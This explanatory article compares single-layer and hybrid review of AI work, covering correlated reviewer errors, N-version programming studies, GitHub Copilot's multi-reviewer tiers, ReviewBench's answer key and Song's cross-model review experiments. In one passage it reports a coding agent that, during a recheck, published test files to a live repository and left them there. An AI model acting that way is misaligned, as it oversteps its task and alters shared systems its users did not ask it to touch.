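# Hybrid and single-layer review of AI work, compared by task type and risk level

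## What review layers are and how to compare them

Review of AI work means checking what an AI system has produced before anyone relies on it. The work can be a program, a set of accounts, a translated manual or a legal brief, and the reviewer can be a person, a second AI system, or the same system checking its own work. In the simplest arrangement, one reviewer reads the work once and accepts or rejects it. Many organisations add further checks, hoping that each will catch errors the earlier ones missed. The extra checks cost money, take time and reject some good work, and they do not always catch what the first one missed. Whether they are worth having depends a good deal on the type of work and the consequences of an error.

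In an April 2026 court filing, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell asked a New York bankruptcy court for emergency relief on behalf of the liquidators of the Prince Group. The AI tools used to draft it invented case citations, misquoted authorities and produced legal sources that do not exist, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors*. Bloomberg Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Apologizes to Judge for AI Hallucinations* (2026) reports that a partner apologised to the judge and admitted that the firm had not properly reviewed the citations. The firm's training course tells lawyers to "trust nothing and verify everything", according to The Star's *AI ‘hallucinations’ created errors in court filing, top law firm says* (2026). A secondary internal review also missed the errors, PYMNTS reported, and lawyers for the other side found them.

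The motion was supposed to have two layers of review, but the firm had not followed its own policy on the first, and the second let the same errors through. Anyone who counted the two as separate chances to catch a mistake would have overestimated the protection.

### The arrangements

In *single-layer review*, one reviewer goes over the work once, and that reviewer's verdict is final. For the motion, one lawyer would look up every citation and then sign or refuse to sign.

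In *parallel checks*, several reviewers examine the same work without seeing each other's findings, which are then combined. The rule for combining them matters as much as the number of reviewers. For example, a law firm can hold back a motion if any lawyer objects, or only if all of them do.

In a *revision loop*, also known as recursive revision, the author revises the work in response to the reviewer's criticism, and the new version may be reviewed again. *Escalation* sends a case to a stronger or more expensive reviewer, often a person, when the case meets a stated condition, such as containing a citation that is in no legal database. *Hybrid review* combines at least two of these methods: parallel checks, a revision loop, and escalation. Some hybrids also have a *checking stage*, in which another reviewer tests the earlier reviewers' findings and drops those that fail.

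Each arrangement reduces one kind of error and can add another.

| Arrangement | Errors it can reduce | Errors it can add |
|---|---|---|
| Single-layer review | Mistakes that this one reviewer can see | Rejections of good work |
| Parallel checks, any reviewer can reject | Mistakes that one reviewer misses and another sees | More rejections of good work |
| Parallel checks, all must agree to reject | One reviewer's false alarms | Real mistakes that only one reviewer saw go through |
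| Revision loop | Mistakes the author can fix once told of them | New mistakes in the revised version |
| Escalation | Cases beyond the first reviewer's ability | Wrong verdicts by the stronger reviewer on cases the first had right |
| Checking stage | False alarms from earlier reviewers | Correct findings dropped by mistake |

### The measures

Four measures describe a reviewer's verdicts. *Recall* is the share of real errors that review finds, and the *miss rate* is the share it misses. *Precision* is the share of a reviewer's warnings that point to real errors. The *false rejection rate* is the share of correct work that review rejects. Recall alone is a poor measure of a reviewer, because one who rejects everything has perfect recall but is useless.

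A revision loop needs more, because finding an error does not fix it. *Uptake* is how often a correct criticism changes the next version of the work. A *repair* turns a wrong answer right, and *damage* turns a right answer wrong. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes cases of all three among coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run programs on their own. One agent had written a search pattern for dates in log files. A separate AI critic tried it on a line where the date came before the network address, the pattern failed, and the agent repaired it. In another task, the critic correctly reported that a program did not clean up after itself, but there was no uptake because the agent reached its 45-minute limit before it had fixed anything. A third agent, told to recheck finished work, published test files to a live code repository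 during the recheck and left them there. It failed a task that it had passed in a run without the recheck.

Two further numbers matter to whoever receives the work. The *released error rate* is the share of outputs passing review that are wrong, and the *automation rate* is the share of tasks released without a person reviewing them. The two trade off, because a system can lower its released error rate by sending nearly every task to a person, but this brings its automation rate close to zero.

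### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong. A single reviewer who misses 30% of errors and rejects 5% of good work catches 70 of the 100 errors and rejects 45 of the 900 good outputs. The remaining 885 outputs are released, and 30 of them are wrong.

If a second reviewer has the same rates, either one can reject an output, and we assume for now that the two make mistakes independently, both miss an error with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so the pair catches 91 of the 100 errors. Both accept a good output with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, so the pair rejects about 88 good outputs. If both must reject an output to hold it back, the pair catches only 0.7 × 0.7 × 100 = 49 errors, fewer than one reviewer alone, and rejects about 2 good outputs.

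| Arrangement | Errors caught | Good outputs rejected | Errors released | Released error rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 100 | 10.0% | – |
| One reviewer | 70 | 45 | 30 | 3.4% | 61% |
| Two independent, either can reject | 91 | 88 | 9 | 1.1% | 51% |
| Two independent, both must reject | 49 | 2 | 51 | 5.4% | 96% |
| Two with correlated misses, either can reject | 79 | 88 | 21 | 2.5% | 47% |

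The pair outperforms the single reviewer on recall under one rule but not the other, and the results are reversed for precision. Whether two reviewers are better than one therefore depends on both the rule and the measure.

The same rule can require very different amounts of reading, depending on which outputs the second reviewer sees. Two full reviews of 1,000 outputs take 2,000 readings. If the second reviewer reads only the 885 outputs that the first passed, the result is the same as under "either can reject", and the total falls to 1,885. If the second reads only the 115 that the first rejected, the result is the same as under "both must reject", and the total falls to 1,115. Designers often place a second reviewer after a first who raises many alarms because the second can remove most of the false ones with little reading, though this arrangement cannot catch errors that the first reviewer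 never flagged.

In the last row of the table, the reviewers' misses are no longer independent. Each reviewer still misses 30 of the 100 errors, but both miss the same 21, where independence would give 9, so the pair catches 79. Reviewers who miss the same errors more often than they would by chance have *correlated errors*. The second reviewer catches 21 of the 30 errors the first missed if their misses are independent, but only 9 of the 30 in this example. In both cases, adding the second reviewer means rejecting about 43 more good outputs, assuming that wrong rejections stay independent. That is about two good outputs lost for each extra error caught when misses are independent, and nearly five when they are correlated.

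Correlation between reviewers helps catch errors when both must reject. Under that rule, the correlated pair catches 61 errors and the independent pair 49, because correlated reviewers agree more often about what is wrong. In either case, agreement between reviewers is less informative than it seems.

### The evidence against independence

The classic test of independence comes from software written by people. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run side by side, and the majority answer is used. If the versions fail independently, most of them are very unlikely to fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson tested whether they do fail independently in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

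Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, and had to pass 200 random test cases to qualify. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on one million more cases, comparing each program's 241 results per case with those of a well-tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time.

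The probability that two or more programs fail on the same input by chance is one minus the probability that at most one fails, which can be calculated from each program's failure rate. Over a million cases, this gives about 126 joint failures, a figure derived from the test statistic Knight and Leveson report. They counted 1,255, about ten times as many. On two inputs, eight programs failed together. All the common faults in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, so a shared classroom does not explain them. Some were errors in geometry. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but wrong when a computer rounds. More than one programmer, checking whether three points lie on a line, forgot that the angle between them can be 180 degrees as well as zero. About half of all the faults involved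 two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, and that people working separately will make mistakes in the same places.

Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result holds for one application. The programs were short (327 to 1,004 lines), and the result suggests that N-version systems may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that they fail to help. Defenders of the method still objected, and Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some had misdescribed the work. Butler and Finelli went further in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argued that for software that must almost never fail, experiments cannot establish independence, and the informal arguments for it are too weak to justify adopting it as an axiom.

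Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. Forty-eight programs passed the entrance test. Two or more of them failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Voting still reduced the average number of failures per million from 387 for a single program to 131 for a vote of three. The worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst trio 419 times, so voting removed the most extreme failure counts. But it barely helped at the 95th percentile, where single programs failed 429 times and trios 419. Many of the agents had drawn the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them, and voting can't correct a mistake that the voting programs share.

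*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the theoretical benefit remains in practice, using twelve models and 224 programming problems. If one program fails F₁ of T tests and another fails F₂, they would share F₁F₂/T failures on average by chance (9 in the example above, where each misses 30 out of 100). The actual overlap was far larger. A vote of five programs raised the share of fully correct solutions from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 0.44 of the gain expected if failures were independent. When all the programs came from one model, that fraction fell below 0.3.

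The evidence so far concerns authors, and reviewers have an easier job in some respects because the work already exists. There is less evidence on reviewers, but it points the same way. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in programs, tutorials and presentation scripts. In one pair of reviews, a fresh session of the model that had written the material found 56 errors, and a model from another developer found 64. They had 35 in common and found 85 between them, whereas the formula predicts that independent reviewers would have had about 24 in common and found about 96. Two reviews by the first model found only 64 between them, so adding a different reviewer was still much better than repeating the first. These numbers are uncertain. Song is the sole author, an automatic matcher decided which errors counted as found without anyone checking its decisions by hand,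 and the first model found between 29 and 56 errors depending on the run. The pattern is stronger in panels of AI judges, which rate answers rather than list errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones.

### Matched budgets

A second layer always takes extra resources, which could have gone to the single reviewer instead. In the worked example, one reviewer given the time of both would have to cut the miss rate from 30% to 9% to match the independent pair's recall, but only to 21% to match the correlated pair's. If one arrangement gets twice the resources, the comparison cannot separate the value of a second reviewer from the value of more effort. A *matched budget* gives both arrangements the same amount of money, tokens (the units of text in which AI providers count and charge for work) or reviewer time.

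The choice of baseline makes a large difference in practice. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, audited nine studies of AI systems in which several models work together. Such teams are usually compared with a single model that answers once. The team beat that baseline in 123 comparisons that also had a result for a single model answering several times, with the answers combined, typically by majority vote. Against this stronger baseline, the team's advantage vanished in 53 of the 123. In one set of results, from Choi and colleagues (2025), a single answer was right 67.0% of the time and a five-agent debate 71.5%, an apparent gain of 4.5 points. But a plain vote over five separate answers, taken before any debate, reached 74.7%, so the debate took more computation than the vote and lowered accuracy.

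Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists six resources that can differ between two systems: reasoning tokens, total tokens, money, elapsed time, the number of independent attempts, and calls to outside tools. Nobody can equalise all six at once, so the proposal is to name in advance which ones will count. A system's gain then counts only if the system it is compared with had at least as much of the named resources. The claimed gain is refuted if a system with no more of those resources did as well or better. The audit mostly concerns debates over questions with a short right answer, where counting votes is easy, but a majority vote can't be taken over five different critiques of a legal brief. For such work, the fair comparison is with several separate attempts plus one further model call to read them all and select or merge them.

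The rule can be applied to the coding agents. Zhang and colleagues compared a separate critic with a repeated self-check, which meant telling the agent that its finished work had been rejected and asking it to look again. On Terminal-Bench, a set of automatically marked command-line tasks, the self-check raised costs to between 1.60 and 1.76 times the baseline and gained at most 6.0 percentage points. The critic, a cheap model, brought total cost to between 1.13 and 1.25 times the baseline and gained 5.9 to 9.5 points. The best critic design gained more than the self-check and cost less, so its gain counts when cost is measured in money. Going from one critic to four gained 3.1 points for a third more money, but this is harder to judge because the comparison does not show what one critic using a stronger model would have gained for the same money.

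Reviewers and authors can also share a budget. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) models a job that passes from one AI agent to the next, where each step after the first has a fixed number of tokens to divide between a summary, the agent's own work, a verifier and one retry. In this model, verification lowers the loss if a checked step fails no more often than an unchecked step in which the agent spends the verifier's and retry's tokens on the work itself. Even an accurate verifier with high recall may not meet this condition, because it can leave the agent too few tokens for its own work.

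Experiments that compare layered and single-layer systems on equal budgets have had mixed results. In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), a team of planner, executor and critic failed to beat one agent with the same number of model calls, and only tied with it when given two to three times the computing. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) found a benefit from using several verifiers to check computer-generated practice websites for AI agents. With a single verifier, 70.4% of the tasks on those sites were feasible, compared with 87.4% when several coordinated verifiers used nearly the same number of tokens. The second result deserves some caution because it comes from the developers of the winning method, but the mechanism is believable. Instead of repeating the whole inspection, the system aimed each follow-up check at the kind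 of defect that an earlier repair was most likely to have affected.

There is a theoretical reason to expect mixed results. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that if no participant has relevant evidence beyond what all of them share, no amount of discussion can add information about the right answer. (This is the data-processing inequality of information theory.) A second reader may still help, because an imperfect reader does better with more thinking, but one reader could have put in that extra effort. The proof does not cover a reviewer with outside evidence. A second lawyer who reads a motion only for plausibility has the same evidence as the first, while one who looks up the cited cases in a legal database brings in new evidence. That lookup is nearly all the work needed to catch invented citations.

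### Task type and risk

Uses of review differ in two main ways, and the citation example shows the first, *task type*. Here that mainly means whether anyone can check correctness objectively. It is possible to check whether a citation exists or a program passes its tests, but competent people can disagree about whether a brief argues its case well. Without an objective check, reviewers have more trouble finding errors and researchers have more trouble measuring how well reviewers do, so results from one kind of task may not carry over to the other. Zhang and colleagues compared automatically marked tasks with 18 visual and interactive ones, such as small games, which human raters judged by comparing results side by side. Telling the agent to check its edits as it worked raised scores on Terminal-Bench by 3.5 to 5.4 points, but the version they tried on the visual tasks did slightly worse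 than giving no such instruction. Showing the critic the agent's whole working record, rather than only its changes, improved results on Terminal-Bench and worsened them on the visual tasks.

*Risk* is the harm that a missed error would do and whether anyone can undo it. It affects which combining rule to choose. In the 1980s the Swedish State Railways ran two separately written programs to control signals around Gothenburg, and Knight and Leveson report that the lights went red whenever the two disagreed. It makes sense to let either program stop the traffic there, because a false alarm delays a train but a miss may wreck one. Similarly, for automatic detectors of false AI statements, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) note in *LAAF*, a systematic review of accountability in AI applications, that no threshold for flagging a statement is right everywhere and that the choice should depend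 on the consequences of a miss and a false alarm in that particular setting. Whether a whole extra layer is worth adding likewise depends on whether the harm avoided outweighs the money spent and the good work lost.

Few such measurements exist. In a review of 122 studies, Chaturvedi and colleagues found that most proposed mechanisms for holding AI systems to account, including human oversight, had been argued for rather than measured. No published study appears to compare a full hybrid with single-layer review across several task types and risk levels. The available evidence comes from narrower studies, and what each one shows depends on which layers the researchers compared and whether the budgets were equal.

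Difficulty is separate from risk. Difficulty affects how many errors reviewers miss and, if Knight and Leveson are right about hard spots, how often they miss the same ones, but it doesn't indicate how much harm a missed error will do. A misplaced decimal point in a drug dose can kill a patient even though it takes no expertise to see, while a subtle gap in the proof of a puzzle may get past every reviewer and harm nobody. A system that escalates only the cases its first reviewer finds hard will send the puzzle to an expert and may let the wrong dose through.

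## Code and technical documents: several reviewers against one

A programmer who wants to change a shared program usually submits the change as a *pull request*, which a colleague reads before it joins the main code. Colleagues are slow to review, mostly because they have other work. At Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, the median wait for a first review across internal projects was often hours, according to *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026). An AI reviewer answers in minutes, and each additional AI review costs cents or dollars and doesn't interrupt another engineer. Several companies now run panels of AI reviewers that few teams would assemble from people.

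Checking whether a reported bug is real is fairly easy, since someone can run the program or read the surrounding code. Counting the bugs that reviewers missed is much harder, because nobody has a complete list of the bugs in a real pull request. Researchers either plant errors themselves, as Song did, or pool everything that people and machines have found in real changes and treat the pool as the complete list, as GitHub does. Both methods can distort the results.

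### How Copilot merges several reviews into one

GitHub sells an AI reviewer called Copilot code review. In June 2026 it had a low and a medium effort level, and the medium level sent the pull request to a stronger model (Help Net Security, *GitHub Copilot app launches as desktop home for AI coding agents*, 2026). GitHub replaced those levels with Lite and Balanced in August (*Copilot code review effort levels are generally available*, 2026). In November it rebuilt both tiers around several reviewers and added a third tier, Max, for high-stakes changes. Its engineers explain the design in *More agents, fewer blind spots*, a post in Releasebot's *GitHub Release Notes*.

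In every tier, the reviewers read the pull request in parallel, with the same instructions and tools, and without seeing each other's findings. Copilot then groups the findings that describe the same problem and decides which ones to show the author. In Lite, it decides by voting. In Balanced and Max, another AI agent checks the findings, opens more files if needed, and drops any findings that turn out to be unfounded.

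GitHub illustrates the difference with a change that adds a cache, a temporary store of recent results, to a product catalogue. All three reviewers notice that the code gives the expiry time in seconds instead of the milliseconds the cache requires. Two notice that renaming a product leaves the old name in the cache. One wrongly warns that a missing product will crash the page, because a file outside the pull request already handles that case.

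If a finding needs only one vote, the author is told about both real bugs and the false alarm. If it needs two, the author is told about only the real bugs. If it needs three, the author isn't told about the renaming problem. A checking agent can rule out the false alarm without counting votes, by opening the other file and seeing that the page won't crash.

Suppose four reviewers work independently and a finding needs two votes to reach the author. A bug that each reviewer flags 60% of the time reaches the author 82% of the time, but one that each flags 20% of the time does so only 18% of the time, slightly less often than with a single reviewer. The break-even point is about 23%, so the rule improves detection of bugs that each reviewer flags more often than that and worsens it for the rest. The rule also reduces false alarms. One that each reviewer raises 10% of the time appears in only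 5% of merged reviews, compared with 34% if a single vote were enough. Two votes work well in this example because each reviewer raises the false alarm less often than either bug, but reviewers may flag a subtle bug just as rarely as a false alarm. Requiring three votes raises the break-even point to about 77%, and if all four must agree, even the bug that each reviewer flags 60% of the time reaches the author only 13% of the time.

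Voting also relies on reviewers raising different false alarms, but four copies of one model may well make the same mistake. In Song's data, reviewers from outside the author's model family raised 1,995 false alarms. A keyword search attributed 187 of them to gaps in the reviewer's training, including 136 in which the reviewer said that a tool or feature the author had used did not exist. Nobody checked this classification by hand, but a reviewer that lacks knowledge of a new tool will presumably raise the same false alarm on every run. Voting would then accept the false alarm, while a checking agent could look the tool up.

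### What the tiers find and what they cost

GitHub published these results for the final versions of the three tiers. The models come from OpenAI (the GPT series) and Anthropic (Claude).

| | Lite | Balanced | Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 4 × GPT-5.6 Luna | 3 × GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 × GPT-6.1 Sol, 2 × Claude Opus 5.5, 2 × GPT-6 Astra |
| Merging | Voting | Checking stage (GPT-6 Astra) | Checking stage (GPT-6.1 Sol) |
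| Recall | 57% | 61% | 67% |
| Precision | 69% | 75% | 73% |
| Findings per review | 1.24 | 1.14 | 2.01 |
| Critical findings per review | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| Critical findings that authors fixed | 59.9% | 70.0% | 76.3% |
| Median cost | $0.19 | $1.18 | $7.90 |
| Average cost | $0.27 | $1.50 | $9.27 |
| Median time | 3.8 min | 3.9 min | 12.4 min |
| 90th-percentile time | 7.3 min | 7.8 min | 20.0 min |

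Max costs about 40 times as much as Lite at the median and raises recall by ten percentage points. Whether that is a good deal depends on what a bug costs. Multiplying findings per review by precision gives about 0.86 real issues per review for both Lite and Balanced, and 1.47 for Max. At average review costs, a team pays around 32 cents per real issue with Lite, $1.75 with Balanced and $6.30 with Max, and each additional issue that Max finds over Balanced costs about $13. An engineer tracing a fault in a running system will cost more than that within a morning, so even Max looks cheap for important code, though it isn't worth the money or the twelve minutes for a corrected typo.

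The advantage of Balanced over Lite is less clear than the order of the tiers suggests. Lite reports more critical problems per review, and although authors fix a smaller share of them, it still leads to more critical fixes, about 0.35 per review compared with 0.29 for Balanced. Balanced leads only when moderate problems are also counted, with 0.73 fixes per review compared with 0.65 for Lite. The extra dollar mostly buys fewer false alarms, which may be worth it if engineers would otherwise stop reading the comments.

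These comparisons are rough because the tiers did not review the same work. GitHub's experiments on Lite and Balanced involved 1.4 million pull requests, some from outside customers, while the 30,000 reviews for Max were all internal to GitHub and Microsoft, as Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* also notes. Dividing the number of real issues each tier found by its recall gives an estimate of how many there were to find, about 1.5 per pull request for Lite, 1.4 for Balanced and 2.2 for Max. Either the pull requests Max reviewed contained more issues, or GitHub's recall estimate inflates the total when a reviewer finds more.

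The second possibility is real. GitHub estimates recall by comparing Copilot's findings with the problems that other agents and people reported on the same pull request. A bug that everyone overlooked does not count as a miss, so the true recall of all three tiers is probably lower than the table shows. A separate AI agent labels each finding's severity and judges whether the author fixed it. A fix is only an indirect sign that the criticism was right, since authors don't act on some correct criticisms for reasons unrelated to the reviewer.

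### One reviewer against an ensemble

The Copilot tiers all use several reviewers, and they differ in their models, the number of reviewers and how Copilot merges the findings. Comparing them therefore can't show what a team gains by moving from one reviewer to more. GitHub came much closer to testing this when it compared an ensemble version of Lite, which merged several independent runs into one review, with the single reviewer it was using in production at the time.

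Help Net Security's *GitHub’s ReviewBench puts AI code reviewers to the test* compares the results with those of that single reviewer. Recall rose by 13.6%, which would, for example, take a reviewer from 50% recall to about 57%. The share of comments that led to a code change rose by 8%, and the cost of a review fell by 8%. The feedback also focused more on critical and moderate problems, with fewer minor suggestions.

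Parallel checks beat single-layer review in this test, and they cost less. The single reviewer's larger budget makes the result stronger. The lower cost also implies that GitHub changed more than the number of reviewers. If the ensemble had four members, as the released Lite does, each one cost less than a quarter as much as the reviewer it replaced, so each must have used a cheaper model or done less work. Several cheap reviewers therefore did better than one expensive reviewer, at least by GitHub's own measures, in which an AI model decided whether a comment had prompted a change. The test doesn't support the broader claim that four reviewers are better than one.

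In the post that Releasebot carries, GitHub's engineers make the same claim in general terms. They say that at a fixed price, several smaller reviewers built on complementary models often outperform one reviewer with a stronger model. They explain that if a reviewer has probability p of flagging a particular bug, the probability that at least one of n independent runs flags it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 60%, two runs find the bug 84% of the time and three runs 94%.

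The formula applies to one bug at a time, and it overestimates how many bugs repeated runs will find when applied to an average. Suppose a model flags each bug in one half of the set 90% of the time and each bug in the other half 30% of the time. Its average is still 60%, but two runs find only 75% of the bugs, and three find 83%, because the extra runs mostly find the easy bugs again. Knight and Leveson proposed the same effect for programmers, who tended to make mistakes on the same hard inputs. GitHub reports that returns start to diminish after the third run.

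Adding a second model helps if it struggles with different bugs than the first. In an extreme case, one model would flag half the bugs 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time, while the second model would do the reverse. Running each model once would then catch 93% of the bugs. Real models are nowhere near this complementary, so the gain from mixing them has to be measured.

### Two models or the same model twice

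GitHub measured the gain from combining models on ReviewBench, its public benchmark for AI code reviewers. It tested repeated runs of GPT-6.1 Sol, repeated runs of Claude Opus 5.5, and combinations of the two, and plotted the best result at each price. At $3 per pull request, the best single-model setup caught 61.3% of critical bugs and the best combination caught 66.2%.

Both sides of this comparison had the same budget, and the single-model side could also spend it on several runs. The 4.9 points are therefore the gain from mixing models alone, since the baseline already includes the gain from extra reviewers. This figure may be slightly too high. The mixed setups include those that use only one model, so the best mixed result at any price can't be lower than the best single-model result. Picking the best from a longer list of setups tends to produce a small gain even if mixing doesn't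 help, and ReviewBench has only 219 pull requests to average out the luck.

The answer key is a bigger concern. ReviewBench draws its pull requests from 187 public repositories in 19 programming languages, with small single-file changes deliberately under-represented. GitHub built the key, which it calls the golden set, in three stages:

1. It collected candidate problems from human reviewers, from later changes to the same code, from analysis tools and from AI models.
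2. It merged the candidates that described the same problem.
3. It assessed each remaining candidate against a shared set of criteria and kept those that passed.

The assessment removes false candidates but can't add bugs that none of the sources noticed. More importantly, an AI model that contributed to the answer key has an advantage when it is later tested, because it is likely to find the same bugs again. The size of the advantage depends on how much of the key came from that model. Suppose one company's reviewer contributed 45% of the entries and, when tested, finds 80% of those and 50% of the rest. Its recall would be 63.5%. A rival that does equally well on the rest but finds only 50% of the first reviewer's entries would score 50%.

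The same problem can affect the comparison between one model and two. If models from both families contributed to the key, each will do well on its own entries and a mixture will do well on both sets. Some of the 4.9 points could then come from how GitHub assembled the key and would not carry over to a team's own bugs. ReviewBench partly compensates with a second set of scores, in which an AI judge credits valid findings outside the key, but GitHub mainly compares systems by recall against the key.

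Song's study avoids this problem because the number and position of the planted errors were fixed in advance. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces in Korean: ten short Python programs, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. In separate sessions, it then added five errors to each, ranging from false statements and contradictions to missing functions. Song compared ten ways of reviewing the pieces and ran each one three times on every piece, for a total of 900 sessions. Four used the model that had written the piece, either in the original conversation or in a new one. The other six used outside models: OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5, the stronger Pro and the cheaper Flash.

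Song found that one fresh Claude session plus one GPT-5.4 review caught 56.7% of the planted errors, while two fresh Claude sessions caught 42.7%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 7 to 22 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. Song compared the mixed pair with two reviews by GPT-5.4 on the 29 pieces for which every session had worked. The mixed pair matched 82 of 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews matched 76. That four-point gap could easily be luck, since its interval runs from −2 to 10. Switching to the strongest reviewer and running it twice might therefore provide most of the 14-point gain. In GitHub's $3 test, which also used the best single model as its baseline, mixing gained four or five points. The agreement between two such different measurements is some reason to believe the figure, though neither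 is strong evidence alone. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised Song's total only from 56.7% to 58.0%.

There are other reasons not to rely on the 14-point gap. Across the three runs, mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors and same-model pairs found between 30.0% and 42.7%, so the gap compares the highest result from each. Song matched the number of reviews but not their token use, which most of the sessions didn't record. The comparison also leaves out false alarms, which add up across reviewers just as correct findings do. A single fresh-session review averaged 1.4 correct findings and 3.1 false ones.

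Song ran the same comparison on ReaLMistake, an older public collection of errors in AI answers, and found a gain of half a point, which is indistinguishable from zero. This is a weak test because the reviewers were early-2024 models that only had to decide whether an answer contained any error. In two other side studies, on recession dates and on price spikes at farm auctions, every kind of reviewer got every scored case right, so a second reviewer could not have improved the results.

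### Code, tutorials and presentation scripts

The results varied by type of work. Song scored each review by F1, which combines precision and recall and is high only when both are high.

| F1 | Author's model, fresh session | GPT-5.4, shown only the work | GPT-5.4, also shown the original request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 40.7% | 29.8% | 37.2% |
| Tutorials | 24.5% | 40.7% | 42.1% |
| Presentation scripts | 20.7% | 25.8% | 15.4% |

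On code, the model that wrote the program was its best reviewer. Of its findings, 46.9% matched a planted error, compared with 35.6% for GPT-5.4 with the original request, though GPT-5.4 had higher recall (40.0% against 36.7%). Song suggests that the model raises fewer false alarms because it understands its own programming habits. This explanation is plausible but untested.

On tutorials, all six conditions with outside models scored higher (30.1% to 42.1%) than all four with the author's own model (17.4% to 24.5%). The difference is probably real, at least for these models and these ten tutorials. In the first run, 20 of Claude's 30 fresh-session reviews were in English, and Song's automatic matcher compared their wording with Korean descriptions of the errors, so it may have missed errors they had correctly identified. But Claude's other reviews in that run were mostly in Korean, and those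 conditions scored no higher on tutorials.

I would not read much into the presentation scripts.

 

GPT-5.4 did better than the author's model on the scripts when given only the work, but worse when also given the original request. With ten scripts and no confidence intervals, the reversal may be noise.

The result for tutorials fits poorly with the usual advice to save the thorough review for code. GitHub suggests Lite for documentation updates and small fixes, and Balanced for complex logic, security-sensitive code and changes that affect several services. This makes sense for limiting harm, since a mistake in a tutorial rarely brings down a service. But Lite uses four copies of one model, and Song's results suggest that this model is poorly suited to checking the documentation if it also wrote it. A single review by another company's model might catch more mistakes for the same money.

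The type of error mattered as well. A fresh session of Claude found 48% of the false statements and 37% of the contradictions, but only 19% of the missing functions. GPT-5.4 found 58%, 53% and 21%, respectively. Changing the reviewer helped a good deal with errors in the text but hardly at all with omissions. To find an omission, a reviewer needs some idea of what the complete work would contain. Closer reading doesn't provide that, and showing GPT-5.4 the original request didn't provide enough of it.

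### A second look in the same conversation

The simplest way to add a layer is to ask the model to review its work again in the same conversation. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, compared this with opening a new session in which the model sees the finished work but not the conversation that produced it. The repeat review did worse on every measure, with 21.0% precision and 22.7% recall, against 31.5% and 27.1% for the new session. It also scored below a single review in the original conversation (26.2% and 28.3%), although that difference was not statistically significant in the one run where Song tested it.

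Part of the low recall comes from the instructions. Song told the model to concentrate on parts it had not mentioned the first time, so its second list would naturally leave out some errors it had already reported. Counting the combined findings of both reviews is fairer, but the repeat still did clearly worse than the other kinds of second review. In the first run, a review in the original conversation plus a repeat matched 53 of the 150 errors. Two fresh sessions matched 64, and a review in the original conversation plus one by GPT-5.4 matched 77.

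Another preprint by Song reported that a second round increased false positives by 62% without improving recall. Song now mentions that result without relying on it, because none of the earlier preprints has been peer reviewed. The proposed explanation is that a model that is shown its own earlier verdict builds on it instead of reconsidering it. A model that has already listed the obvious problems also tends to add more when it is told it may have missed something, even if there is nothing left to find.

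The records behind these studies have a serious weakness. Song rechecked them and found that 92% of the descriptions in one run of self-reviews appeared word for word in the script that had written the results file, so nobody could confirm that a model had produced them. Song dropped the run, which removed most of the evidence for an earlier claim that a fresh session beats even a single review in the original conversation. The remaining gap in F1 is 1.5 points, which could easily be due to chance. The other records for Claude also lack raw output, so nobody can check them in the same way. Song also excluded 14 sessions in which an outside model crashed, timed out or returned something unreadable, failures that a team using these models would have had to handle.

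The scoring can err in both directions. The matcher can credit a finding that points to the right line for the wrong reason, and it counts a genuine flaw that Claude introduced by accident as a false alarm because the flaw was not on the list. Reviewers whose precision looks poor, at around 30%, may be somewhat better than that. Despite these faults, the results still show that a second review in a fresh session beats a second look in the same conversation. This is also the easiest finding to act on.

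### Specialist panels and second opinions

Cloudflare gives each AI reviewer different instructions. Its engineers first gave a model the changed lines and a general request to find bugs, and got vague suggestions, invented syntax errors and advice to add error handling to functions that already had it. They replaced this with up to seven specialized reviewers, each covering an area such as security, performance, documentation or compliance with the company's engineering rules. A coordinating agent removes duplicates, rates how serious each problem is and posts one comment. The system can approve clean code or block a change, and it has run on tens of thousands of merge requests (pull requests).

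Cloudflare credits the system with "impressive accuracy", but the contrast between the two designs comes from the people who built them. They call their first attempt a "half-baked prompt", and the specialists can also search the rest of the code. A single reviewer with good instructions and the same access might have closed much of the gap.

A small exercise by Song compared changing a reviewer's specialist role with changing the model. Three models each audited two software libraries as an attacker, a defender and a designer. Two audits by the same model in different roles shared 23% of their combined findings on average, compared with 15% for audits by different models in the same role. Changing the role produced different findings, and changing the model varied them more. But nobody checked whether the findings were correct, and low overlap doesn't show that reviews are better, since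 reviewers that invented problems at random would overlap least.

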